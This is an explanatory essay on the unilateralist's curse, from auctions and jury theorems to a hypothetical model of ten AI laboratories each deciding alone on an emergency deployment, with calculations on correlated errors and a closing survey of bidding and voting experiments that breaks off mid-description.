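# The unilateralist's curse and emergency AI deployment by the most pessimistic actor

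## What the unilateralist's curse is

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take an action more often than it should when any one member can take it on its own judgement, even if all members mean well. Suppose that each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation weighs the benefits and harms separately. Nineteen decide against a release, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the harms, goes ahead, and lowers the global average temperature by almost one degree. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the phenomenon and introduced it with this example in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

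Bostrom and colleagues call a situation unilateralist when each of several actors can start, or block, something that affects all of them. Such situations are fairly common. In the mid-nineteenth century many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, did so, reportedly saying that a few of them "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. But acting alone is not always a mistake. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, revealing a secret that perhaps four governments had each chosen to keep. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether it was wrong to do so. The curse is a claim about how often groups in this position err, so a single case can neither prove nor refute it.

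### The winner's curse

The idea comes from the study of auctions. In 1971 three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield tried to explain why the industry was earning so little from its drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, set out their reasoning. Several companies bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them. Each relies on its own experts, whose estimates are right on average, but oil underground is hard to measure, so some estimates are far too high and others far too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most and win. It then either loses money or earns less than it expected. According to Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, the engineers had noticed that the auctions their company won were not a random sample of the auctions it had entered.

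Bidders' estimates could differ greatly. In a 1969 sale of drilling rights on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Thaler considers these figures consistent with a winner's curse, though they do not prove that anyone bid irrationally. The danger also grows with the number of bidders. The three engineers wrote that a company should feel "ill" after winning a tract against fifty others.

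Bidders can overpay in this way only if there is a fact about the object's value that they can get wrong. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), contrasts a raw diamond, which dealers want for its resale value, with a charity dinner with a celebrity. The dealer who wins the diamond learns that every other dealer thought it was worth less, which suggests the winning bid was too high. The winner of the dinner learns only that other people wanted it less.

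Bostrom and colleagues applied the diamond dealer's problem to people who act for the common good. Actors in their model want to take a step if it is good for everyone, whereas a bidder wants to buy if the purchase is worth the price to her. In both cases the most favourable estimate leads to the action, and that estimate is likely to be too high.

### The model

V* is the true value of the step compared with not taking it. If V* is negative, the step does more harm than good. There are N capable actors (those with the means to take the step), and none of them knows V*. Each forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error d, independent of the others' errors. The errors have distribution F, where F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x. An actor takes the step if its estimate is above zero.

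Now suppose that V* is negative. An actor will rightly hold back unless its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means larger than −V*. The probability that one actor holds back is therefore F(−V*). The step remains untaken only if all N actors hold back, and because their errors are independent, the probabilities multiply to F(−V*)^N. The probability that at least one actor wrongly goes ahead is what remains:

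P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

If the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the true value V* is −1, each actor has an 84% chance of correctly judging that the step is harmful.

| Capable actors (N) | Probability that at least one takes the harmful step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Each actor in the last row is exactly as good a judge as the single actor in the first, and only the number of actors differs. With twenty, as in the aerosol example, it would be surprising if they all held back. An earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), *The Unilateralist's Curse*, contains a short proof that the probability of at least one actor going ahead rises towards certainty as N grows, since the probability that all of them hold back is a number below one raised to the power N, which shrinks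 towards zero. The exception is when errors have a ceiling and the step is so bad that no possible error could make it look good.

The probability that someone acts also depends on how large the harm is relative to the spread of the estimates. With five actors, that probability is 84% when V* is −0.5, 11% when it is −2, and below 1% when it is −3. Someone is therefore very likely to take a mildly harmful step, which does little damage, but usually no one will take a glaringly bad one. For five actors, the expected loss (the harm multiplied by its probability) is largest when V* is about −1. The curse can still lead to the worst disasters, because if actors disagree wildly about a possible catastrophe, even an enormous harm may lie within one standard deviation of zero. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) argues that "the curse bites harder" for rare disasters because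 such disagreement is to be expected. Rare disasters leave little data, so each actor's view depends heavily on its choice of model.

The group is much less likely to make the wrong choice when the step is good. If V* is +1, each of five actors has a 16% chance of wrongly declining, but the group misses the benefit only if all five decline, which happens about once in ten thousand times. One overly enthusiastic actor is enough to cause the harm from a bad step, while an overly cautious actor does no damage as long as another will act.

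### Why the highest estimate decides

The curse can arise even when no actor is selfish or reckless. In this calculation, all N actors want the same thing, and their errors are as likely to be too low as too high. Selfishness can make matters worse, because an actor may then knowingly take a step that is bad for others. So can a general bias towards optimism, which would mislead even a lone actor. Bostrom and colleagues treat both as problems separate from the curse. A general bias towards pessimism would work against the curse and might balance it for a while, but as long as large errors remain possible, the probability of a wrongful act still rises with the number of actors.

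The result may seem to conflict with the idea that crowds judge better than individuals. The classic version of that idea is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, which concerns a group choosing between two options by majority vote. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) formulates it, the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) size of the group and approaches certainty, provided that every voter has the same better-than-half chance of being right and the voters' judgements are independent.

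The actors in the table meet those conditions because each is right 84% of the time, independently of the others. If five of them voted and kept to the result, the harmful step would win a majority only 3% of the time. If each can act alone, someone takes it 58% of the time. With eleven actors, the figures are less than 0.5% and 85%. The actors hold the same opinions in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the group turns opinions into an outcome. A majority vote depends on the middle of the range of estimates, where independent errors tend to cancel, while unilateral action depends on the highest estimate, and each new member adds another chance of an unusually high one. Bostrom and colleagues therefore call the curse, in a sense, the obverse of Condorcet's theorem.

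The curse also has a reverse form, in which any one actor can block something that needs everybody. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" illustrates this with a Norse myth. Hel, goddess of the underworld, promises to release the god Baldr if all things, alive and dead, shed a tear for him. One giantess refuses, so Baldr stays in the underworld. Similarly, each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. Some vetoes merely serve a national interest, but others may reflect an honest belief that the resolution would do harm.

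The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If a resolution has a true value of +1 and each of five members vetoes it whenever their own estimate falls below zero, the chance of a mistaken veto is again 58%, because the lowest estimate decides. Requiring unanimous consent would therefore replace the problem of too many harmful acts with the problem of too many blocked good ones.

### What the model assumes

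The model assumes that the actors share goals and are all trying to estimate the same V*, the contribution to the common good. If the twentieth nation releases its aerosols because it cares about its own harvests and very little about anyone else's, the problem is a conflict of interest, which better information about the climate would not remove. Real decisions often involve both conflicting interests and mistaken estimates, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of an act the curse explains.

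It also assumes that errors are independent, which is probably the least realistic part. People who never speak to each other may still rely on the same evidence and methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such common influences usually make judgements positively correlated, so that when one person is wrong, others are more likely to be wrong too. This correlation weakens the curse. If all the actors make an identical error, ten are no more likely than one to take the harmful step, so the probability stays at 16%, and a majority vote would not reduce it. The figures in the table are therefore best read as an upper range for actors of this quality. The true risk depends on how much of their thinking they share.

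The step must also have the same value whoever takes it, just as the tract of land is worth the same to every oil company. This is plausible for publishing a secret, which does much the same damage whoever publishes it, but less plausible where skill or equipment affects the result.

Finally, each actor follows its own first estimate, and nobody can intervene afterwards. An actor that understood the situation could demand a higher estimate before acting, much as a careful bidder bids below her own valuation. A group could also agree to what Bostrom and colleagues call a principle of conformity, under which members become less ready to act alone. Later checks can help too. Armstrong argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because the later stages of drug development exist largely to catch such dangers. He thinks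 the curse deserves most attention where society lacks such protection, and he names future artificial intelligence as a case that combines extreme risks, weak regulation and new technology.

### Emergency deployment of AI

With advanced AI, the drastic step is an emergency deployment, which means using a powerful AI system before its safety is established, in order to prevent a catastrophe expected from others' AI. The decision involves both the default risk, which is the probability of catastrophe without the deployment, and the risk of the act, which is the probability of catastrophe with it.

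A developer might consider such a deployment because waiting may not be safe. Karnofsky (2022), in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, describes an "AI deployment problem", the question of how and when to deploy powerful systems while unsure both how safe they are and how close others are to deploying their own. At least one leading company, Claude's developer Anthropic, has accepted part of this reasoning. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. It argued in its new policy that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, this could lead to "a world that is less safe" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Declining to pause is a much smaller step than an emergency deployment, but both assume that holding back also has dangers.

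If preventing catastrophe is all that counts, emergency deployment looks worthwhile to any developer that thinks deploying is less risky than not deploying. The developer that rates deployment most highly will therefore tend to be unusually pessimistic about what others will do and unusually confident in its own system.

Here, though, the assumption that the value is the same whoever acts comes under strain, since one developer's system may really be safer than another's. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds this difference into a model of two developers racing for a prize that only the first can win. If both systems are equally safe, a catastrophe costs a developer the same whether it or its rival deploys, so the cost drops out of the decision to go first. If a developer believes its own system safer, it has an additional reason to go first, which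 Tan calls the saviour premium:

D × (π_self − π_rival)

D is the cost of a catastrophe, and the two π terms are the probabilities the developer assigns to its own system being safe and to its rival's being safe. A developer that puts these at 80% and 60% has a premium equal to a fifth of D. Because the premium grows with D, this developer has more reason to hurry if it expects a catastrophe to be worse.

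Tan presents this result as a formal statement of the unilateralist's curse, but the two have different mechanisms. The developers in his model also want the prize for themselves, and the premium would exist even if their beliefs were perfectly accurate. If a rival was certain to deploy, a developer whose system really was safer would reduce the danger by going first. The curse arises when developers have to estimate their own advantage and some get it wrong. The largest premium will then tend to belong to a developer that has overestimated how much safer its system is.

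## A worked case: ten laboratories and one emergency deployment

Ten laboratories have each built an AI system that could stop everyone else's dangerous AI but might also cause a catastrophe itself. None has established that its system is safe, and each decides alone whether to deploy it. The case is hypothetical, and its numbers don't come from any study. It extends the model to a decision that depends on two uncertain estimates instead of one.

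One estimate is the default risk, q, which depends mostly on facts about other people, such as how close rivals are to deploying and how careful they will be. The other is the risk of the act, a, which depends mostly on the laboratory's own system but also includes any danger from rivals that deployment would not remove. A laboratory that cares only about avoiding catastrophe deploys if it thinks q is greater than a. The value of acting, V*, is therefore q − a. If a rival were otherwise certain to deploy, V* would be the same difference in safety as in Tan's saviour premium.

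Suppose the true default risk is 30% and the true risk of the act is 50%, whichever laboratory acts. Deployment would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, so every laboratory should hold back. The laboratories don't know the true risks, but their estimates are right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points for q and 10 for a. All errors are normally distributed and, initially, independent.

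Errors of this size are plausible because laboratories have so little to measure. As *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* points out, climate researchers have tested models, records of past temperature changes and precise concepts, while estimates of the risk from misaligned AI rely on abstract arguments and rough analogies. Experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% on average, but nobody can yet check such figures against outcomes. The error in q is the larger of the two here because a laboratory can test its own system but can only guess at its rivals' plans.

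### How two errors add up

A laboratory that overestimates the default risk by 15 points but judges its own system correctly compares a 45% default risk with a 50% risk from deploying, and holds back. One that judges the default risk correctly but underestimates the risk from its own system by 10 points compares 30% with 40%, and also holds back. A laboratory that makes both mistakes compares 45% with 40% and deploys. Neither mistake is unusual, since each is only one standard deviation from the truth.

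When errors are independent, their variances add. The variance of q − a is 15² + 10² = 325, which gives a standard deviation of about 18 points. A laboratory deploys if its combined error is more than 20 points in the wrong direction, which has a probability of about 13%. The probability that at least one laboratory deploys is 51% with five laboratories and 76% with ten. If both kinds of error were twice as large, the probability with ten laboratories would be 97%.

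If one of the ten laboratories knew the true risks, it would hold back, but this would hardly help because the other nine would still produce a deployment nearly three times out of four. As before, this assumes that every laboratory follows its own estimate. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves that following one's own estimate is not the best policy for an actor who considers why nobody else has acted.

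### What the deploying laboratory believes

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models how errors pass through arrangements of judges, such as hiring panels and auctions. When several judges assess the same thing and the highest judgement wins, the winner's average error is

σ × m_N

where σ is the standard deviation of one judge's error and m_N is the average of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws m_N is about 1.54. The most extreme of the ten laboratories therefore overrates deployment by about 28 points on average, and sees a benefit of 8 points where there is really a harm of 20.

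The two sources of error contribute to those 28 points in proportion to their variances, so pessimism about the world accounts for 225/325, or about 69%, and misplaced trust accounts for the rest. On average, the most extreme laboratory believes the default risk is about 49% and the risk of the act is about 41%, so it need not have an outlandish opinion on either question.

If all the laboratories agree on a, the most pessimistic one decides, because the laboratory with the highest q also has the highest q − a. If they all put a at its true value of 50%, the probability of a deployment is 9% with one laboratory, 38% with five and 62% with ten. Differences in q alone would therefore account for most of the risk of deployment. If the laboratories instead all agreed that q was 30% and disagreed only about a, the probability with ten would be 21%.

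When laboratories disagree about both the default risk and the risk of their own systems, the most pessimistic one may hold back while another deploys. Suppose one laboratory puts the default risk at 55% and the risk of its own system at 60%, while another puts them at 45% and 38%. Only the second deploys, because only it thinks its system is less risky than the default, even though the first is more pessimistic about the default. Still, for any two laboratories in the example, the more pessimistic one also rates deployment more highly about 81% of the time.

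Real laboratories might also differ in how safe their systems are. Suppose that half the variance in their estimates of a came from real differences and half from error. The most extreme of the ten would still estimate its risk at about 41% on average, but its true risk would be about 46%, far above the default risk of 30%. The selection would favour safer systems to some extent, but half of the apparent advantage would come from error.

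### When one attitude affects both estimates

A laboratory's two errors may have a common cause. Someone who distrusts AI in general will tend to overestimate the danger from rivals' systems and also the danger from their own. These errors partly cancel, because the first makes deployment look better and the second makes it look worse. If r is the correlation between the two errors, the variance of q − a is

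15² + 10² − 2r × 15 × 10

With a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 175, so the standard deviation falls from 18 points to about 13. The probability that at least one of the ten laboratories deploys falls from 76% to 49%. On average, the most extreme laboratory estimates both risks at about 47%, so its case for deploying is very weak.

The effect would be the opposite if a developer had too much faith in its own people and too little in everyone else's. It would then overestimate q and underestimate a, and the two errors would reinforce each other. With a correlation of −0.5 between the errors, the standard deviation rises to about 22 points, and the most extreme of the ten laboratories estimates the default risk at 51% and the risk of acting at 38%.

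| Laboratories | Errors unrelated | Distrust of all AI (r = 0.5) | Distrust of others' AI, trust in one's own (r = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| 5 | 51% | 29% | 63% |
| 10 | 76% | 49% | 86% |

The danger therefore depends on what a laboratory is pessimistic about. Fear of other developers does not restrain it from deploying, whereas fear of AI as a technology does, at least in part, because its own system is also AI.

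### When the laboratories share an error

So far each laboratory has made its own mistakes, but laboratories that read the same papers and hire from each other would share some of them. The effect of this can be calculated by splitting each laboratory's error into a part that all of them share and a part of its own. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) uses this device to simulate panels of AI advisers. Applied to the laboratories, the error of laboratory i in judging q − a is

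e_i = σ × (√ρ × Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) × ε_i)

Z₀ is the shared part, ε_i is the laboratory's own part, and both are independent standard normal variables. The correlation between any two laboratories' errors is ρ. Once Z₀ has a given value, only the independent parts remain, and the probabilities of holding back multiply as before. Averaging over all the values that Z₀ might take gives the probability that at least one laboratory deploys:

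P = 1 − E[ Φ( (−V* − σ√ρ × Z₀) / (σ√(1 − ρ)) )^N ]

Here E stands for the average and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. If ρ is zero, this reduces to the original formula. If ρ is 0.5, the probability is 13% with one laboratory, 36% with five, 49% with ten and 60% with twenty. If errors were independent, it would be 94% with twenty laboratories.

Additional laboratories matter less because each one repeats the shared error and adds only an error of its own. If the shared error makes deployment look about 13 points worse than it is, few laboratories come close to deploying, and ten laboratories produce a deployment only 5% of the time. If it makes deployment look 13 points better, five laboratories already produce a deployment 81% of the time, so adding five more raises the chance only to 97%.

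Shared errors also make it less useful for the laboratories to pool their opinions. According to Arbuzov, the average of k judgements has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

The second term shrinks as k grows, but the first stays the same. Equivalently, k judges are worth only k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten laboratories' estimates removes about as much error as averaging 1.8 independent ones.

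| Ten laboratories | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 76% | 49% | 13% |
| All act on the average estimate | 0.02% | 7% | 13% |

Correlation weakens pooling more than it weakens the curse. At a correlation of 0.5, the ten laboratories are as likely to produce a deployment as four or five independent ones, but their pooled estimate is less informative than that of two independent laboratories. Pooling still cuts the risk of deployment from 49% to 7%, so it is well worth doing. But if every laboratory overestimated the default risk by 25 percentage points for the same reason, even the average of a thousand estimates would favour deployment.

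Measurements on AI models suggest how strong such correlations can be. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. The models were grading answers, and the errors of laboratories judging catastrophic risk may be more or less correlated than theirs. But a laboratory that asked such models to assess its plans would take on some of their shared errors.

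### Why the most extreme actor moves first

The calculation so far applies to a decision made at a single moment. If the laboratories can act at any time, the one with the highest estimate will also tend to act earliest. Suppose the true value of q − a starts at −60 points and rises by 10 points a year, as rivals come closer to deploying and safety research improves the laboratories' own systems. Deployment becomes worthwhile after six years, but a laboratory that overestimates q − a by 20 points will think it worthwhile after four.

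A single laboratory would be as likely to act too late as too early. The first of ten laboratories to act would have an average error of 28 points and would deploy almost three years too early. The second would become willing to deploy about a year later. A group whose errors average zero can therefore be consistently early, because only the first deployment counts.

A laboratory that deploys early also acts before further evidence can correct its errors. In the original example, with q − a fixed at −20, suppose that another year of testing would halve every laboratory's errors. If all ten waited for the results, the probability that at least one would still favour deployment would fall from 76% to about 12%. But a laboratory that already thinks deployment is worthwhile has no reason to wait unless it values the evidence. Once it deploys, it may be unable to undo the decision, even though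 the laboratories that waited can still change their minds.

Waiting can also make the system safer. Tan assumes that the remaining risk shrinks exponentially with time spent on safety research, so that each equal stretch of research removes the same fraction of it. If one more stretch halves the risk of deploying, it falls from 50% to 25%, below the default risk of 30%. Deploying would then be a mistake today but the right choice after that research, provided that the default risk had not changed.

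If the most pessimistic laboratory expects a rival to deploy next month, evidence that will arrive next year is of no use to it. An exaggerated fear of rivals therefore makes deployment look better and waiting look worse, and it may lead a laboratory to turn down tests that would show the fear is exaggerated.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model when rivals would choose to wait. Two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop their AI while safety improves at a fixed rate. Once the leading system gets ahead of what is safe, both firms face a risk of disaster, which continues during a pause until safety catches up. When the risk is low enough, both firms race. At intermediate levels either racing or restraint can be stable, and at high levels only restraint can. Hiding new abilities from rivals makes restraint harder to sustain,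 because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger makes firms more cautious because a more powerful system only adds to the danger. The laboratories in the ten-laboratory case become more willing to act as the default risk rises, because an emergency deployment is supposed to remove a danger that others have created. Anyone who believes the deployment will succeed can treat rising risk as a reason to hurry. That belief is particularly important for a pivotal act, a single action meant to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI.

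### Ordinary products and the least worried developer

Most AI systems are released for commercial reasons. A company compares the expected profit from a release with the risk, and has little need to estimate what would happen if nobody released anything. If companies differ only in how dangerous they think a release would be, the least worried will release first. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, expects that as more actors become able to build advanced systems, some will be overconfident that their systems are safe or dismissive of the harm those systems could do. He compares this to the winner's curse.

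The laboratory most willing to release an ordinary product can be very different from the one most willing to deploy as an emergency measure. In the version of the example where distrust of AI raises both of a laboratory's estimates, with a correlation of 0.5, the laboratory least worried about its own system puts the risk of deploying at 35% on average and the default risk at 18%. It would not deploy as an emergency measure, because it thinks deploying would increase the risk. The laboratory keenest on an emergency deployment puts both risks at about 47% on average. The risks of an ordinary product would be far lower, but the contrast would be the same. A laboratory is more likely to make either kind of deployment if it thinks its own system is low-risk, but fear of what others will do makes only emergency deployment more likely.

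A company's beliefs can make it the first to release, but Carlsmith also mentions greater tolerance for risk and more concern for profit than for the costs to society. A company indifferent to those costs may release a dangerous product even if it has estimated the danger perfectly. A variety of developers does not always lead to disaster, however. Carlsmith points out that pharmaceutical companies also compete to be first, and that regulation, legal liability and market forces may keep their safety standards from collapsing.

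The least worried developer can still prompt the most worried one to make an emergency deployment, because releasing a risky product raises the default risk for everybody. Suppose an eleventh developer, interested only in sales, releases a product that raises the true default risk from 30% to 40%, and all ten laboratories raise their estimates by the same 10 points. If each laboratory's two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that at least one laboratory makes an emergency deployment rises from 49% to 92%. Deploying would still be a mistake, though a smaller one, since it would add 10 points to the risk of catastrophe instead of 20.

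If the release raised the true default risk above 50%, an emergency deployment would be a damaging response to a real threat rather than a mistake, and the company that created the threat would be to blame. An outside observer might find it very hard to tell this from a mistaken deployment, because in both cases a frightened laboratory deploys soon after a careless competitor.

Several works describe a similar chain of reactions. Carlsmith suggests that developers may deploy systems that fall short of their own safety standards because they expect competitors' systems to be worse. Tan warns that a developer that learns its rival is close to success may deploy an unsafe system "in self-defense". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, so a developer that treats its rivals' speed as fixed may overestimate what it gains by hurrying.

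*Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can also reduce the risk of disaster, because developers who learn that they are far apart have less reason to compete. News of a rival's progress could correct an exaggerated fear at the most worried laboratory. The effect depends on whether the rival turns out to be further ahead or further behind than the laboratory believed.

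### What if deployment is the right choice?

A critic could object that these figures assume the answer, because the curse does harm only if the act is actually bad, and the example stipulates that deployment would raise the risk. If the true risk were instead 50% by default and 30% with deployment, a single laboratory would wrongly hold back 13% of the time, but all ten would practically never hold back together.

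This is correct, but nobody knows in advance which situation they are in, so a fair test has to cover both. Bostrom and colleagues cover both cases when they calculate how cautious an actor should be, by averaging over acts whose true value may be positive or negative. Suppose likewise that deployment is equally likely to lower the risk of catastrophe by 20 points or to raise it by 20, and that all errors are again independent. Compared with never deploying, ten laboratories acting alone lower the risk by 2.4 points on average. Letting one of them, chosen at random, decide for everyone lowers it by 7.3 points, and acting on the average of their estimates lowers it by almost 10.

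So the critic is right that unilateral action can be better than a ban, but in this case it is much worse than letting a single laboratory decide. When any of the ten laboratories can deploy on its own, nearly all of the good deployments go ahead, but so do 76% of the bad ones. A deployment has an 87% chance of being the right choice if a single laboratory decides, but only a 57% chance if any of the ten can deploy, which is little better than the chance before anyone had formed an opinion.

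Unilateral action would do better than a single randomly chosen laboratory only if more than about 82% of the possible deployments were beneficial. David Hornbein argues in a 2020 LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, that the benefits of unilateral action far exceed the costs in most areas. He names people such as Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, who did great good by acting without general approval. But we can now judge what those people did, and their examples provide little evidence of how often an untested AI system would prevent a catastrophe. Hornbein also accepts that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, call for particular caution.

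He also points out that many forces already discourage people from acting alone, including loyalty, punishment and the pressure to conform. In the example, these forces would raise the threshold for deployment. If each laboratory deployed only when it estimated a benefit of at least 10 points, the probability of a harmful deployment by one of the ten would fall from 76% to 39%, while a beneficial deployment would still be almost certain to go ahead. These forces could therefore offset part of the curse, but it is much less certain that they would restrain a laboratory that believed it was preventing a catastrophe.

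In a comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Matthew Barnett (2025) raises a different objection. He argues that AI companies appear to race mainly because they hold different views about the benefits and dangers of AI. He thinks each company already has good reason to weigh the risk, because a catastrophe would also kill the people who caused it, so he sees "a dispute over facts and forecasts" rather than a failure to coordinate.

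That may be a good reply to the claim that companies knowingly take risks at everyone else's expense, but it does not answer the unilateralist's curse, which needs only a disagreement over facts. Barnett relies on a model by the economist Chad Jones in which a single planner weighs the benefits of AI against its dangers. A single planner may make a mistake, but when ten laboratories decide separately, the one that acts tends to be the one that has made the largest mistake.

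## Auctions, votes and geoengineering in the laboratory: do people correct for the curse?

In the worked case, each of the ten laboratories deploys whenever its own estimate favours deployment. A more careful laboratory would notice that its decision changes the outcome only if the other nine all hold back. It would then ask what deployment is worth given that nine equally good judges have decided against it. Conditioning on being the one who acts in this way makes deployment look worse than it does on the laboratory's own evidence alone.

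A rational bidder in an auction reasons in a similar way. She works out what the object would be worth if everyone else had bid less, and bids no more than that. Economists call this bid shading. (A bidder who has to pay what she bids also shades to leave herself a profit, but she would do that even if she knew exactly what the object was worth to her.)

### How cautious a rational actor would be

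Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an actor's estimate of a step's value should be before the actor takes the step. In their example, the true values of steps follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of one, and so do the errors in the actors' estimates. A lone actor should take the step if its estimate is above zero. If two actors are able to take the step, each should do so only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if four are able to, only if it is above 1.

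The threshold for two actors is 0.54 because each actor has to discount its estimate twice. First, half of the variation in estimates is error, so when an actor's estimate is 0.54, the true value is only 0.27 on average. Second, if the other actor has declined, its estimate must have been below 0.54, which lowers the expected value to zero. With any estimate below the threshold, acting would do more harm than good on average.

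If a step's true value is −1, at least one of four actors will take it 50% of the time when each acts on any positive estimate, but only 9% of the time when each waits for an estimate above 1. The extra caution does little harm, because a step with a true value of +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

The same method gives a threshold for the ten laboratories. Suppose, as before, that deployment is equally likely to lower the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points or to raise it by 20, and that the laboratories' errors are independent. Each laboratory should deploy only if it estimates a benefit of at least 28 points. That is more than deployment could achieve, but an estimate that high is much more likely if deployment is beneficial than if it is harmful. With this threshold, at least one laboratory would deploy about 4% of the time if deployment is harmful, down from 76%, and still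 98% of the time if it is beneficial. On average the laboratories would lower the risk by 9.4 points, almost as much as if they had pooled their estimates.

To find its threshold, an actor has to know how many others could act, how much the values of such steps vary, how large everyone's errors are and whether those errors are independent. It must also know that the others are using the same threshold. If each of the ten laboratories wrongly believed that it had only one capable rival, it would set its threshold at about 10 points, and a harmful deployment would happen about 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually make such calculations, partly because the value of a real step is seldom a single number.

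*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the seemingly simpler rule of holding back whenever nobody else has acted would defeat itself. If everyone followed it, their inaction would reveal nothing about their opinions, and each actor would again have reason to trust its own judgement.

The post works out a stable strategy for 15 researchers deciding whether to publish a risky paper, when each has a good or bad impression of it that is right 75% of the time. Under this strategy, each researcher with a good impression publishes with a probability of only about 15%. Even perfectly rational researchers would then publish a harmful paper 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone followed their first impression, and would fail to publish a beneficial one 18% of the time.

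A result about juries helps to explain why. According to *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026), Duggan and Martinelli proved in 2001 that when a single vote is enough to acquit, a very large jury of rational voters reaches the right verdict only if jurors can receive arbitrarily strong evidence of innocence. By the same reasoning, a large group whose members can each act alone will make the right choice only if someone can have overwhelming evidence in favour of acting. Such evidence is possible if errors are normally distributed, but not if a researcher's impression is never more than 75% reliable. A developer may be in much the same position as that researcher if no available test could come close to proving its system safe.

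### What bidders do

Capen, Clapp and Campbell (1971), the Atlantic Richfield engineers who first described the winner's curse, advised companies to bid lower when they had more rivals or were less certain of a tract's value. Their evidence was the oil industry's low returns, which could have had other causes. In a laboratory, an experimenter can fix the object's value and measure how much the winner overpays.

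Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students at Boston University. Every jar was worth $8. The students underestimated this value, guessing $5.13 on average, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so the winners lost about $2 on average.

Practice helps, but people may learn quite narrow lessons from it. Kagel and Levin (1986) studied bidders who had already taken part in such auctions. In groups of three or four they usually made a profit, but in groups of six or seven they bid more aggressively and lost money. Rational bidders would have become more cautious about their estimates as the number of rivals grew. The participants seem to have learned how much to bid in small auctions without learning why.

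A simpler auction makes it possible to measure how far experienced bidders have corrected. As *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) describes, Avery and Kagel (1997) gave each of two bidders a private number between 1 and 4. The prize was worth the sum of the two numbers, and the higher bidder won it at the price of the lower bid. A naive bidder with the number x assumes that the other number is average and bids x + 2.5. A rational bidder considers the case in which she only just wins, which means that the other number is about the same as hers, and bids 2x. Experienced bidders followed, on average, the rule

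B(x) = 1.34x + 1.99

The slope would be 1 for naive bidders and 2 for rational ones, so the experienced bidders' slope was about a third of the way from naive to rational. A bidder with the lowest number, 1, should bid 2 but would bid 3.33 under the experienced bidders' rule. Inexperienced bidders were more likely to be naive.

People can overpay even when they have no rivals. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) describes the "acquire a company" problem, in which a buyer makes an offer to a seller who knows what the company is worth. The company is worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller, but the seller accepts only if the offer at least matches the company's value to him. The buyer therefore has to consider what the seller's acceptance would reveal about that value.

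Charness and Levin (2009) turned this into a game with cards, half of them worth 20 and half worth 119. An offer of 20 wins only the cards worth 20 and earns 10 on each. An offer of 119 wins every card, gaining 59.5 on half of them and losing 89 on the other half. About half of the participants chose the high offer, although it loses money on average. *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (Esponda and Vespa, 2012) points out that even a buyer who ignored what acceptance reveals should have preferred the low offer. Overbidding can therefore have causes other than a failure to condition on winning.

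Firms may do better than students. "Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed" cites Hendricks and colleagues (2003), who found that firms' bids in US federal auctions were impressively rational. Firms that bid regularly can compare their estimates with what they later find, and those that keep overpaying may go out of business.

### Voters who must imagine being decisive

Bidding involves so many calculations that it is hard to tell which one people get wrong. Esponda and Vespa designed a voting game that removes almost all of them. A computer draws a ball from a jar of ten red and blue balls. The participant knows how many balls of each colour are in the jar but can't see the one drawn. The participant and two computerised voters, which can see the ball, each vote for red or blue. If the majority names the right colour, the participant wins $2.

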